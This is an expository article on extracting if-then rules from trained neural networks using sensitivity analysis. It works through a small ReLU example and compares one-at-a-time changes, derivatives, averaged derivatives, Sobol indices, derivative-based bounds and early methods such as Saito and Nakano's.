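# Sensitivity analysis, rule extraction from neural networks, and the limits of approximately correct rules

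## Neural networks, if-then rules and the aim of rule extraction

Sensitivity analysis of a neural network means changing the network's inputs, or taking derivatives with respect to them, and recording how the output changes. Rule extraction means producing if-then rules that describe a trained network. Since 1988, researchers have combined the two, using the recorded changes to write general rules about the network's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

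*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 distinct methods, the earliest from 1988, and reports that most suit networks with few layers. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) also covers other kinds of machine-learning model. It analyses 132 methods and reports runnable software for only 27.

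### Why people wanted rules

An early motive for extracting rules from neural networks came from expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules supplied by specialists. Collecting these rules was slow, and *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes the hope that a network trained on past cases could supply some of them. S. I. Gallant's 1988 medical network had input units for symptoms, hidden units for diseases and output units for treatments, and the system could print if-then rules to justify a conclusion. According to Baron, doctors judged the rules "reasonable". Many of the rules were irrelevant, however, so Gallant offered the system as an aid to the engineers who build expert systems, not as a replacement for them.

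Later writers cared more about trust. In *Explanation from Neural Networks*, a thesis partly funded by Rolls-Royce, Corbett-Clark (1998) names aircraft, power stations and medicine as fields where an unexplained classification may be unacceptable. The thesis also lists credit assessment, where a refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) adds certification, giving self-driving cars and power grids as examples. An official who has to approve such a system would like a statement about all the inputs it might meet, and a single rule can cover infinitely many inputs. It is less clear whether a rule that is only approximately correct can support an approval.

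### A network as a function

A feed-forward network consists of many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, called a unit, takes some numbers x1 to xn and computes

y = σ(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b).

Training sets the weights w and the bias b, which are constants from then on, and σ is the unit's activation function. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the inputs, each later layer computes from the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the result. The units between the input layer and the last layer are called hidden units. Once training stops, the network is a mathematical function N that always gives the same output for the same input.

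The sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and passes 0.5 at z = 0. Most of the early work on rule extraction assumes it. Another activation function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit is therefore either off or passing its sum along unchanged, so for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network reduces to linear arithmetic. Wurm's small example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, because the second unit switches on at x = 1 and cancels any further growth in the first. Larger ReLU networks are also made up of linear pieces. Thirty units allow up to 2^30 on-off patterns, about a billion, though many may never occur.

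A classifier turns the output into a class, for instance by comparing it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class changes. The weights determine this boundary, but no part of the network stores it as a list or formula. Corbett-Clark complained that the weights "do not lend themselves to simple analysis".

The running example is a network small enough to work through by hand:

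N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.2),

where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, so that the inputs fill the unit square. It has one computing unit, with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.2. Call an input "safe" when N = 0 and "unsafe" when N is above 0. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum is 1.0, the output is 0 and the input is safe. At (0.9, 0.6) the output is 0.3, so that input is unsafe. The decision boundary is the straight line x1 + x2 = 1.2, which crosses the square from (0.2, 1) to (1, 0.2), and points on the line itself count as safe. Above the line lies a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 0.8. Its area is 0.32, which leaves a safe region of area 0.68.

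### What a rule is

Wurm defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ is a condition on the network's output alone. The rule applies to the network if the implication holds for every possible x. A single input that satisfies φ but whose output fails ψ makes the rule false, even if the rule holds for 99.9% of inputs. Much of the literature is less strict and scores a set of rules by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree.

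Rules come in several forms, which differ in what they can express. A box rule gives each input an interval. For the example network, "if x1 is from 0 to 0.6 and x2 is from 0 to 0.6, then safe" is a box rule, and it is true because the sum cannot exceed 1.2. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, obtained box rules from a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. One rule classed a position as safe, meaning that the arm would not hit its table, whenever the second joint's angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3. That rule covered 17.1% of the arm's possible configurations. Surveys usually call box rules "propositional", a class that also allows "and", "or" and "not" between intervals. Ciatto and colleagues found that the great majority of methods produce propositional rules, which they attribute to the simplicity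 of algorithms that can deal with one input at a time.

An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of inputs with a constant. The oblique rule "If x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2, then safe" covers the safe region exactly, but it only restates the network's own formula. Although this rule is easy to read with two inputs, one with two hundred weighted terms would be about as hard to read as the unit it came from.

An M-of-N rule lists N conditions and requires that at least M of them hold (some authors also allow "exactly" or "at most"). *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) gives the example "If 3 of {B, C, D, not(E)} then A", which replaces four rules of three conditions each. The example network also follows an M-of-N rule. If at least 1 of the 2 conditions x1 ≤ 0.2 and x2 ≤ 0.2 holds, the input is safe, because the other variable can add no more than 1.

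The box rule above and the M-of-N rule each cover an area of 0.36. They overlap, and together they cover 0.52 of the safe region's 0.68. They miss two triangles along the slanted boundary. More boxes would shrink these gaps, but no finite number of boxes could close them while keeping every rule true. Thrun had the same problem with the robot arm, whose boundary is curved.

According to Wurm, a perfect set of rules is always correct, determines the output for every input, is small, and can be found by an efficient algorithm. For the two classes of the example network, two oblique rules meet these requirements: N = 0 when x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2, and N > 0 when x1 + x2 > 1.2. But they determine only the class, since a different network, ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.4), satisfies both rules and gives twice the example network's output at every unsafe input.

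Adding more rules would not fix this. Wurm proved that if only one ReLU function satisfies a finite set of box, oblique and M-of-N rules, that function is constant. The proof takes a place where the output slopes, finds a small region there in which each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere, and rearranges the outputs inside that region. The altered network is a different function, but it breaks no rule because it gives only output values that the original already gave in that region. Rules of these forms can therefore describe a ReLU network's classes completely, at least in principle, but they cannot fully specify its numerical output unless that output is constant. The number of rules needed to describe the classes is a separate problem. Thrun called neural networks "their own best description" and doubted that compact rule sets exist for complex ones.

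### Reading the weights or observing the outputs

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the usual scheme for classifying extraction methods. The scheme has five dimensions, but later surveys mostly use translucency, the extent to which a method examines the network's internal structure.

Decompositional methods use the weights to write rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain these rules together to connect the inputs to the outputs. Gallant's procedure, as Baron describes it, shows how to derive a rule for a single unit. Inputs take the value +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown, and the unit counts as true when its weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights are 4, 2 and 1, and there is no bias. If the input with weight 4 is true, it contributes 4 and the others can subtract at most 3 between them, so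 the rule "if the first input is true, then the unit is true" always holds. In general, the program lists the inputs that favour the conclusion, largest weight first, and stops when the listed weights outweigh all the rest.

Rule extraction becomes harder as the number of units grows. A unit with n two-valued inputs can have 2^n input combinations to search, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out. Sigmoid units also don't give clean true-or-false values, so most decompositional methods treat each one as an on-off switch. Corbett-Clark objected that this changes the network's function by an unknown amount, which means the rules describe a different network. Towell and Shavlik, who built one of the best-known methods of this type, had already conceded a similar point. They saw no way to limit how the extracted rules would differ from a network of reasonable complexity, short of copying each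 unit exactly. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports that even decompositional methods with more efficient searches still typically scale only to very small networks.

Some recent systems record the activations of hidden units and learn rules from them. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) runs a standard decision-tree program on the activations in one layer to predict whether a unit in the next layer meets a threshold. In one of its examples, the conclusion is true when a hidden unit's activation is at most about 0.22 or above about 0.75 and false in between, a middle range that would be lost if the unit were treated as either on or off.

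Pedagogical methods ignore the network's weights. They feed it chosen inputs, observe the outputs, and fit rules to the results. Craven and Shavlik made this approach explicit in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* by treating extraction as a learning problem in which the network can be queried at will. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presented TREPAN, a program that uses such queries to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input in which each path amounts to a rule. Nearly half the methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed are pedagogical. Because pedagogical methods need only outputs, they work in principle on any model trained from labelled examples. *NeuroRule* (2026) extends this approach to cases where the original training data are missing. It samples the network and evolves rules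 to match the samples.

Anyone who can read the example network's weights can see the whole boundary at once. Someone who can only probe the network learns that (0.5, 0.5) is safe and (0.9, 0.6) is unsafe, and has to search for the boundary between them. In a network with thousands of units, reading the weights loses most of this advantage, because the boundary depends on all the units together.

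Sensitivity analysis falls on both sides of this division. Changing an input and observing the output requires no knowledge of the weights, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues class such methods as pedagogical. They class a related measure, the causal index, as eclectic, their term for methods that look inside the network but write rules directly from inputs to outputs. The causal index multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Derivatives fit neither label neatly, because calculating them exactly requires the weights, but they can be estimated without the weights by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs. Researchers also classify the same work differently. Towell and Shavlik put Saito and Nakano's 1988 work among the methods that search weights, while Corbett-Clark puts their diagnostic system in a separate category, sensitivity analysis.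 Corbett-Clark thought sensitivity analysis was good for insight into a network but, without rules, did not explain why a particular input received its class.

Turning sensitivities into rules is an attempt to supply that explanation. It involves a large step, from output changes recorded at the inputs somebody tried to a claim about every input that meets the rule's condition. Suppose an analyst who has never seen the formula for N starts at (0.5, 0.5), raises x1 to 0.7 and sees the output stay at 0, then returns to the start and does the same with x2. The natural rule is that the network is safe whenever both inputs are at most 0.7, but at (0.7, 0.7), which the analyst never tried, the output is 0.2. This raises the questions of whether observed output changes can yield a description of the whole network and how far anyone should trust that description.

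## How sensitivity to inputs is measured

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the change in a network's output when one input changes by a finite amount. The analyst used this measure when he or she raised x1 from 0.5 to 0.7 and saw the example network's output stay at 0. Other measures use the slope of the output at a point, the average of such slopes over many points, or the share of the output's variance attributed to each input. These measure different things, and two of them can rank the same network's inputs in opposite orders. Anyone who writes rules from sensitivities therefore has to know what the chosen measure leaves out.

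### Changing one input at a time

Start at an input x, add h to its i-th component, and keep everything else fixed. Write the new input as x + h·ei. The one-at-a-time change is

N(x + h·ei) − N(x).

Dividing the change in output by h, the change in one input, gives the change in output per unit of that input. This is the "elementary effect" of the Morris method, a 1991 technique for screening models with many inputs.

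An elementary effect depends on the size of the step. From (0.5, 0.5), a step of 0.2 in x1 does not change the example network's output, while a step of 0.4 raises it by 0.2, an elementary effect of 0.5. The output is flat until x1 reaches 0.7 and then rises with slope 1, so 0.5 is an average of the two slopes and not the network's slope at any point. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, warn that the Morris method can be inaccurate when a function rises and falls over distances much shorter than the step.

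The starting point can matter even more. The logical AND function outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing either input alone from (0, 0) leaves the output at 0, so one-at-a-time variation suggests that neither input has any effect, but changing either one from (1, 1) flips the output. The example network follows the same pattern at the corners of its square, where it outputs 0.8 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. The effect of one input depends on the value of the other, which is called an interaction. One-at-a-time variation from (0, 0) would not reveal it at any step size within the square.

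The unexplored share of the input space grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the input space is a cube, changing one input at a time from its centre only reaches points on the lines through the centre parallel to the edges. The smallest convex region containing those lines fills 1/n! of the cube for n inputs, which is half of a square but only 1/120 of a five-dimensional cube.

One remedy is to repeat the measurement with the other inputs fixed at different values. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes a "profile" method that sweeps one input through its range while holding the others at several quantiles of the data. The paper criticizes this method because it can produce combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. Morris's method repeats the one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points and records the mean and standard deviation of the elementary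 effects for each input. A large standard deviation indicates either an interaction or a curved response. With r starting points and n inputs, the efficient version needs r(n + 1) evaluations of the network, because each step reuses the output from the previous one.

### The partial derivative

As h shrinks towards 0, the elementary effect approaches the partial derivative ∂N/∂xi, the slope of the output in the direction of xi at one input. For the example network, both partial derivatives are 0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1 at (0.9, 0.9). The slope differs on the two sides of the decision boundary, and software such as NeuralSens uses 0 on the boundary itself by convention.

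In a sigmoid network the derivative varies smoothly, and the chain rule gives it exactly. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, with hidden units and output

hj = σ(vj1·x1 + … + vjn·xn + cj),

y = σ(w1·h1 + … + wm·hm + b).

The slope of the sigmoid at any point is its value times one minus its value. A small change in xi therefore reaches hidden unit j multiplied by the weight vji, passes through that unit with slope hj(1 − hj), and goes on to the output multiplied by wj. Adding up the routes through all m hidden units gives

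∂y/∂xi = y(1 − y) · [w1·h1(1 − h1)·v1i + … + wm·hm(1 − hm)·vmi].

Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, writes the same formula as a product of matrices, with each further layer adding one matrix of weights and one of slopes. Removing all the slope factors leaves the sum of the products wj·vji, which is the causal index. This index is the same for every input, whereas the derivative varies because the slopes depend on how active each unit is.

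The slope factors also cause the derivative's main weakness, which is that it can be close to 0 even when a small change in the input would change the output a lot. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, when the unit's weighted sum is 0. It falls to about 0.007 when the sum is 5 and to about 0.00005 when the sum is 10. A unit in that flat region is saturated, and if every hidden unit is saturated, every derivative is close to 0, whatever the weights. For example, the single unit σ(100(x − 0.5)) has a slope of only about 0.005 at x = 0.4, yet its output rises from almost 0 there to almost 1 at x = 0.6. With ReLU units the derivative can be exactly 0. Both derivatives of the example network are 0 at (0.5, 0.699), although raising x2 by anything more than 0.001 makes the input unsafe.

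Engelbrecht cites work by Fu and Chen, who recommended saturating sigmoid units, which means pushing their outputs close to 0 or 1, to make a network less sensitive to small disturbances in its inputs. Saturation may be good for stability, but it makes the derivative a worse guide to the effect of larger changes.

Computational efficiency is still a strong argument for using derivatives. Finite differences need extra evaluations for every input. Reverse-mode differentiation works backwards from the output through the layers and gives all the partial derivatives together. This takes at most four to six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, according to *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016). That multiple does not grow with the number of inputs.

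Derivatives also depend on units. A slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs before comparing them. For a yes-or-no input, the derivative has no obvious meaning, since no real case lies between the two values. In *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, Montaño and Palmer (2003) proposed a numerical method meant for both discrete and continuous inputs, and concluded that it generally described the inputs' importance better than the alternatives they tried.

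### The network's slope and the world's slope

The chain rule gives the exact slope of the network, which may differ from the slope of whatever the network models. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived formulas for first and second derivatives and compared the results with the true derivatives of a simple sine curve. Baron reports that the network's derivatives were less precise than its approximation of the curve itself.

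Engelbrecht later measured the same gap between the accuracy of a network's outputs and the accuracy of its derivatives. Over fifty training runs on the function sin(2π(1 − z²)), the networks' outputs had an average correlation of 0.992 with the true values on test data, while their derivatives had a correlation of 0.941 with the true derivatives. For a second function, trained on noisy data, the figures were 0.998 and 0.929. Engelbrecht considered the derivatives accurate enough for practical use and noted that better training would improve them. Work by Hornik, White and others gives theoretical grounds for expecting that improvement, since it showed that as a network converges to a smooth function, its derivatives can converge too.

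However, convergence in the limit does not help much with a particular trained network. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Pizarroso and colleagues write that a network which predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives regardless of its structure and training, but Hashem's and Engelbrecht's results suggest that this level of precision is hard to reach. *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the problem by training the network to fit the partial derivatives as well as the outputs. The method is intended for computer-aided design, where a fast network replaces a slow physical simulation and an optimiser follows the network's slopes.

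An extracted rule about the network needs only the network's own derivatives, which are exact. The error that Hashem found matters when an engineer reads the same rule as a fact about a power station.

### Averaging derivatives over data

A power station was one of the first applications. Guo and Uhrig (1992), in *Use of Artificial Neural Networks to Analyze Nuclear Power Plant Performance*, trained a network on a year of data from the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee to predict its heat rate, the amount of heat it uses per unit of electricity. Their conference paper, *Sensitivity analysis and applications to nuclear power plant* (1992), describes weekly records of about 40 measured or calculated variables from the plant's two reactor units. The heat rate kept changing, which may have reduced output by some megawatts, and the staff wanted to know why. One network sorted the records into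 clusters, and a second learned from the cluster centres. The predicted heat rates were within 0.1% of the calculated ones.

Guo and Uhrig then took the partial derivative of the heat rate with respect to each input. Because the derivative differs between input patterns, they averaged it over all of them and ranked the inputs by that average. Baron pointed out that they did not compare their ranking with classical methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that vary most in the data.

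Several measures summarize the derivatives with respect to one input at P data points. The signed mean is their sum divided by P. The mean absolute derivative is the average of their absolute values. The root mean square is the square root of the average of their squares, which gives more weight to points where the function is steep. The maximum is the largest absolute value. The table applies all four to simple functions, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

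| Function | Derivative with respect to | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.2) | x1 or x2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Distance of x1 from 0.5 | x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + 100·ReLU(x2 − 0.99) | x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + 100·ReLU(x2 − 0.99) | x2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The example network's mean of 0.32 equals the area of its unsafe triangle, because the slope is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The second function falls over half the range and rises over the other half, so its slopes cancel and its signed mean is 0. In the third function, x2 has no effect on the output over 99% of its range and then raises it steeply. The two means are the same for x1 and x2, but the root mean square is ten times higher for x2 and the maximum is a hundred times higher.

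Positive and negative derivatives can easily cancel in practice. NeuralSens, an R package, reports the signed mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the derivatives. Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate it on artificial data generated by X1² − 0.5·X2 plus noise, with an irrelevant third input, X3. The trained network's derivatives with respect to X1 and X3 both have means near 0, but their standard deviations are about 2 for X1 and about 0.03 for X3. A second example predicts electricity demand in Madrid from temperature. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so the derivative is negative in winter and positive in summer, and a signed mean over the year would badly understate the effect of temperature.

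A standard deviation of the derivative well above 0 can come from a non-linear relationship or from an interaction between inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues read it as a sign of the first. But the derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which varies from point to point even though the output is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2. A large standard deviation is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't identify the kind of dependence.

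Each of these averages also depends on which data points it includes. If all the points come from the safe region of the example network, all four measures are 0 for both inputs. Even the maximum is only the steepest slope among the points tested. Finding the steepest slope anywhere in a region requires reasoning about whole intervals of inputs instead of samples.

### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity indices based on variance avoid slopes altogether. The best known are the Sobol indices, named after I. M. Sobol’. They start from a distribution over the inputs, here uniform and independent over the unit square, and ask how much of the output's variance each input accounts for. The method splits the function into a constant, a part for each input alone, and a part for each combination of inputs:

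N(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

The constant f0 is the overall average of the output. The single-input part f1 is the average of the output over x2 with x1 held fixed, minus f0. The interaction part f12 is what remains of the output after subtracting the constant and both single-input parts. If the inputs are independent, these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance D. The first-order index of x1 is the variance of f1 divided by D. The total index of x1 is the sum of the variances of all parts that involve x1, including its interactions, divided by D.

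The indices for the example network can be calculated by hand. The average output is 0.085 and the variance D is 0.0269. With x1 fixed, the average output over x2 is (x1 − 0.2)²/2 when x1 is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. This average has a variance of 0.0091 as x1 varies, so the first-order index of x1 is 0.0091/0.0269, or about 0.34. By symmetry, x2 has the same index. The interaction between x1 and x2 accounts for the remaining 0.32, so each total index is 0.34 + 0.32, or about 0.66. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

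A partial dependence plot for x1 would also show the curve (x1 − 0.2)²/2. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that such plots can mislead when inputs interact. Here, when x1 = 0.9, the curve is at about 0.25, but the output can be anything from 0 to 0.7, depending on x2. A first-order index summarises the curve, so it also leaves out this dependence on x2.

The total index can also be defined by changing one input at a time. Let x be a random input, and let x′ be the same input with xi replaced by a fresh random value. Sobol’ and Kucherenko show that the total index is half the average squared difference between the outputs at x and x′, divided by D. Because these changes start from random points throughout the square, they detect the interaction that changes from (0, 0) alone miss entirely. For a continuous function like a ReLU network, a total index of exactly 0 means that the input has no effect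 anywhere in its range.

Sobol indices also have the advantage of working directly on a classifier's class labels. Derivatives do not, because the slope of a label is 0 everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it does not exist. Labelling the example network's safe inputs 0 and unsafe inputs 1 gives first-order indices of about 0.31, an interaction of 0.37 and total indices of 0.69.

An input with a small but non-zero variance-based index can still have a large effect in a small part of its range. In the function x1 + 100·ReLU(x2 − 0.99), x1 accounts for about 96% of the variance and x2 for about 4%. Yet moving x2 from 0.99 to 1 raises the output by 1, as much as moving x1 across its entire range. The index for x2 is low because variance measures how much an input matters overall. The root mean square derivative ranks x2 above x1. Both rankings are correct, but dropping x2 would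 be unwise if the rule must have no exceptions.

Estimating the indices takes many evaluations. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used the Python library SALib on a network with ten hidden units that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 points and found that, even for a network this small, the confidence intervals for different inputs separated only with a large sample. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices.

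As a check, Miao and Matveev retrained the network on those three inputs plus insulin. Its average test accuracy was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs, a difference of about five patients in a test set of 200. A network trained on the other four inputs reached about 69%. These results are decent evidence that the ranking picked out useful measurements, but weaker evidence about the original network, since each retrained network is a different function. They also made the comparison with principal component analysis that Baron had missed in the nuclear study, and glucose, body mass index and insulin were prominent in both analyses. But principal component analysis uses only the data, so agreement with it cannot confirm how the network uses its inputs.

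The inputs are also not all independent of each other. Age and number of pregnancies, two of the eight inputs, tend to rise together. Sampling them independently produces patients who are unlikely to exist, and the network's behaviour on those patients affects the indices. Miao and Matveev considered the Sobol method practically impossible for large image networks, which have thousands of inputs, and used local changes to pixels instead.

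### Bounding a Sobol index with derivatives

Since derivatives are cheap and Sobol indices are expensive, it would be useful to get one from the other. Sobol’ and Kucherenko proved that this is partly possible. Let νi be the average of (∂N/∂xi)² over the whole input cube, which is the square of the root mean square derivative. Kucherenko and Song class νi among the "derivative-based global sensitivity measures". For independent inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1,

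total index of xi ≤ νi / (π²·D).

The proof begins by fixing all the inputs except xi and subtracting from the output its average over xi. The remainder, u, averages 0 as xi runs from 0 to 1, and its slope is still ∂N/∂xi because the part subtracted does not vary with xi. By a classical inequality, the average of u² is at most 1/π² times the average squared slope of u. Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into the variance that involves xi and the right side into νi/π². Dividing by D gives the result. The two sides are equal for the half-wave sin(π(xi − ½)), so no smaller constant would work for every function.

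For the example network, νi is 0.32, because the squared slope is 1 on the unsafe triangle and 0 elsewhere. The bound is therefore 0.32/(9.87 × 0.0269), or about 1.21, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. A second bound in the same paper uses only the largest slope, C, and equals C²/(12·D), or about 3.1 here.

How close the bound is to the true index depends on the shape of the function. Sobol’ and Kucherenko tested a smooth function with fifteen normally distributed inputs, using a version of the inequality for normal distributions, and found bounds at most 26% above the true indices. For a standard test function built from absolute values, which has sharp corners much like those of a ReLU network, they found that the bound was nearly five times the true index for every input.

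Weighting the slopes can tighten the upper bound. The slope at a given value of xi affects the difference between two outputs only if their xi values lie on either side of it, and few pairs lie on either side of a point near either end of the range. Kucherenko and Song therefore multiply each squared slope by ½·xi(1 − xi) before averaging, and divide by D with no factor of π². Much of the example network's slope lies towards x1 = 1, where the weight is small, so its bound falls from 1.21 to about 0.95. This is below 1 but still well above the true value of 0.66. Kucherenko and Song also give lower bounds, the best of which is about 0.22 for this network.

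More recent work tailors the weights to the function. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show that the bound is close when the weight suits the shape of the input's first-order effect. When that effect only rises or only falls, they estimate suitable weights from data. On a flood model, their weighted bounds were clearly tighter than the unweighted ones. Their method treats one input at a time and assumes the inputs are independent. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) extends weighted inequalities to a family of distributions over several variables, also for use in sensitivity analysis.

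By this inequality, the total index must be small if νi is small enough relative to D, so an analyst can treat the input as unimportant to the variance without computing any Sobol index. But a large νi does not imply a large total index. Sobol’ and Kucherenko illustrate this with a function that sums four inputs, each centred at 0, and one interaction term, 50·(x1 − ½)(x2 − ½)⁵. The total indices of x1 and x2 are both 0.289, and those of x3 and x4 are both 0.237, so the four inputs matter about equally. But ν2 is 3.26, more than the other three ν values combined, because the fifth power makes the output very steep near the ends of x2's range. An analyst who used the ν values to decide which inputs belong in a rule would keep x2 and might well discard three others that matter almost as much.

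## How sensitivities are turned into rules

The earliest methods derived the content of each rule from the measured changes in a network's output. Later methods used these sensitivities only to set a threshold or to choose which inputs the rules could leave out, and relied on a person or another program to write the rules.

### Switching symptoms on and off

Saito and Nakano's 1988 system diagnosed diseases from symptoms. Each input was 1 if the patient had a particular symptom and 0 otherwise, and each output stood for a disease. Corbett-Clark describes two measures, called relation factors, that they used to link a symptom to a disease. The first is the change in the disease's output when the symptom goes from off to on and the others stay off. The second is the average effect of changing the symptom in every patient record. Both agreed with the relation factors that doctors used.

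The first factor comes from varying one symptom at a time from a single starting point so, as with the AND function, it is 0 for both symptoms if the network reports a disease only when they occur together. The second factor would be 0.5 for each symptom, provided the records contain all four combinations equally often, but like a signed mean of derivatives, it can hide effects that cancel. For example, if the network reports a disease when exactly one of two symptoms is present, the average effect of adding either symptom over the same records is 0.

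Baxt, who trained a network to diagnose heart attacks, looked at the individual effects instead. For each input, Baxt changed its value in every training case and drew a histogram of the resulting changes in output. According to Corbett-Clark, the two strong peaks in these histograms suggest that changing certain inputs had two distinct effects, depending on the values of the other inputs. Baxt remarked that such relationships "often do not appear to make a great deal of clinical sense" but argued that they must contribute a lot because the network was so accurate. That doesn't quite follow, because a network can be accurate overall even if some relationships it has learned add nothing. The histograms are better evidence that inputs interact. If an input has only two values, and the analyst always records the effect of switching it on, any difference between cases must come from the other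 inputs.

The example network would produce a similar histogram. Raising x1 by 0.2 from starting points spread evenly over the part of the square where x1 is at most 0.8 leaves the output unchanged at 60% of the points, raises it by the full 0.2 at 22.5%, and raises it by a smaller amount at the rest. The two peaks suggest that a condition on x1 alone may not be enough for a rule. They do not identify the other input involved, but sorting the points by x2 would help, because the change is always 0 where x2 is at most 0.2.

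Saito and Nakano searched for rules among combinations of symptoms, whereas Baxt did not turn the histograms into rules. A candidate rule requires some symptoms to be present and others to be absent, and leaves out the rest. With n symptoms there are 3^n candidates, or about 3.5 billion for 20 symptoms. Saito and Nakano therefore limited the number of conditions per rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. With at most three conditions, 20 symptoms give fewer than 10,000 candidates.

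The program tested each candidate rule on two inputs. For the first, it switched on the symptoms the rule required and left the others off. For the second, it also switched on the symptoms the rule excluded. If the network's output indicated the disease for the first input but not the second, the program accepted the rule. Sensitivity analysis produces the rule here, since the conditions come directly from how the output responds to a change. For a single diagnosis, muscle-contraction headache, the search produced 443 rules. Corbett-Clark thought an explanation could probably contain no more than a dozen or so rules and still be comprehensible.

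Corbett-Clark also wrote that these rules were guaranteed to give the same classification as the network. The two tests alone cannot guarantee this, because a rule also covers patients who have some of the symptoms it doesn't mention. Suppose a network reports a disease whenever A − 2B − 2C − 2D is above 0.5, where each letter is 1 if the patient has that symptom and 0 otherwise, and the search allows at most two excluded symptoms. The rule "if A is present and B and C are absent, then the disease is present" passes both tests, since A alone gives 1 and A, B and C together give −3. But a patient with A and D also meets the rule's condition, and the sum for that patient is −1, so the network does not report the disease.

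The guarantee does hold if every unmentioned symptom is treated as absent. Each rule then describes a single combination of symptoms, which the program has already tried, so 443 rules cover at most 443 combinations. The guarantee also holds if no unmentioned symptom can count against the diagnosis. Leaving them all off is then the worst case, so the first test is enough for every patient the rule covers. This requires a cap on excluded symptoms high enough for the rule to list every symptom that could overturn the diagnosis. Otherwise, the program has to try every combination of the unmentioned symptoms. With 20 of them, that takes about a million runs of the network per rule, which is easy for a small network on a modern computer. With 50, it takes about 10^15 runs.

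In 1994, Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia instead estimated the direction of each input's influence from the weights. They looked at the signs of the weights along every path from an input to an output, much as the causal index does, and labelled the input as evidence for the class, evidence against it, or neutral. Their rule for a class is a list of these labels, and they assign each example to the class with the most matching evidence. This gives one compact rule per class, but it assumes that an input always influences the output in the same direction, which Baxt's two peaks give reason to doubt.

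### Growing a box around an example

In 1990, Saito and Nakano proposed a method for inputs that can take any value in a range. Baron calls it the RN method and describes it as growing a region around a training example until the region bumps into the network's boundary. To find rules for a class, the program follows these steps:

1. Pick a training example of the class that no rule covers yet.
2. For each input in turn, find the range of values around the example for which the network still gives that class, keeping all the other inputs fixed.
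3. Combine the ranges into a box.
4. If the box contains a known example of another class, find the ranges around that example in the same way and subtract them from the box.
5. Return to step 1 until the rules cover every example of the class, then join the rules with "or".

One-at-a-time variation supplies both the conditions and the thresholds here, so again it writes the whole rule.

Suppose the program starts from the safe example (0.5, 0.5) in the example network. With x2 fixed at 0.5, the network gives "safe" as long as x1 is at most 0.7. The same is true of x2 when x1 is fixed at 0.5. Step 3 therefore produces the rule "if x1 is from 0 to 0.7 and x2 is from 0 to 0.7, then safe", the same rule that the analyst without the formula wrote after two probes. Although the program searched both ranges thoroughly, the rule is still wrong in a small triangle at the corner (0.7, 0.7), which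 makes up about 4% of the box.

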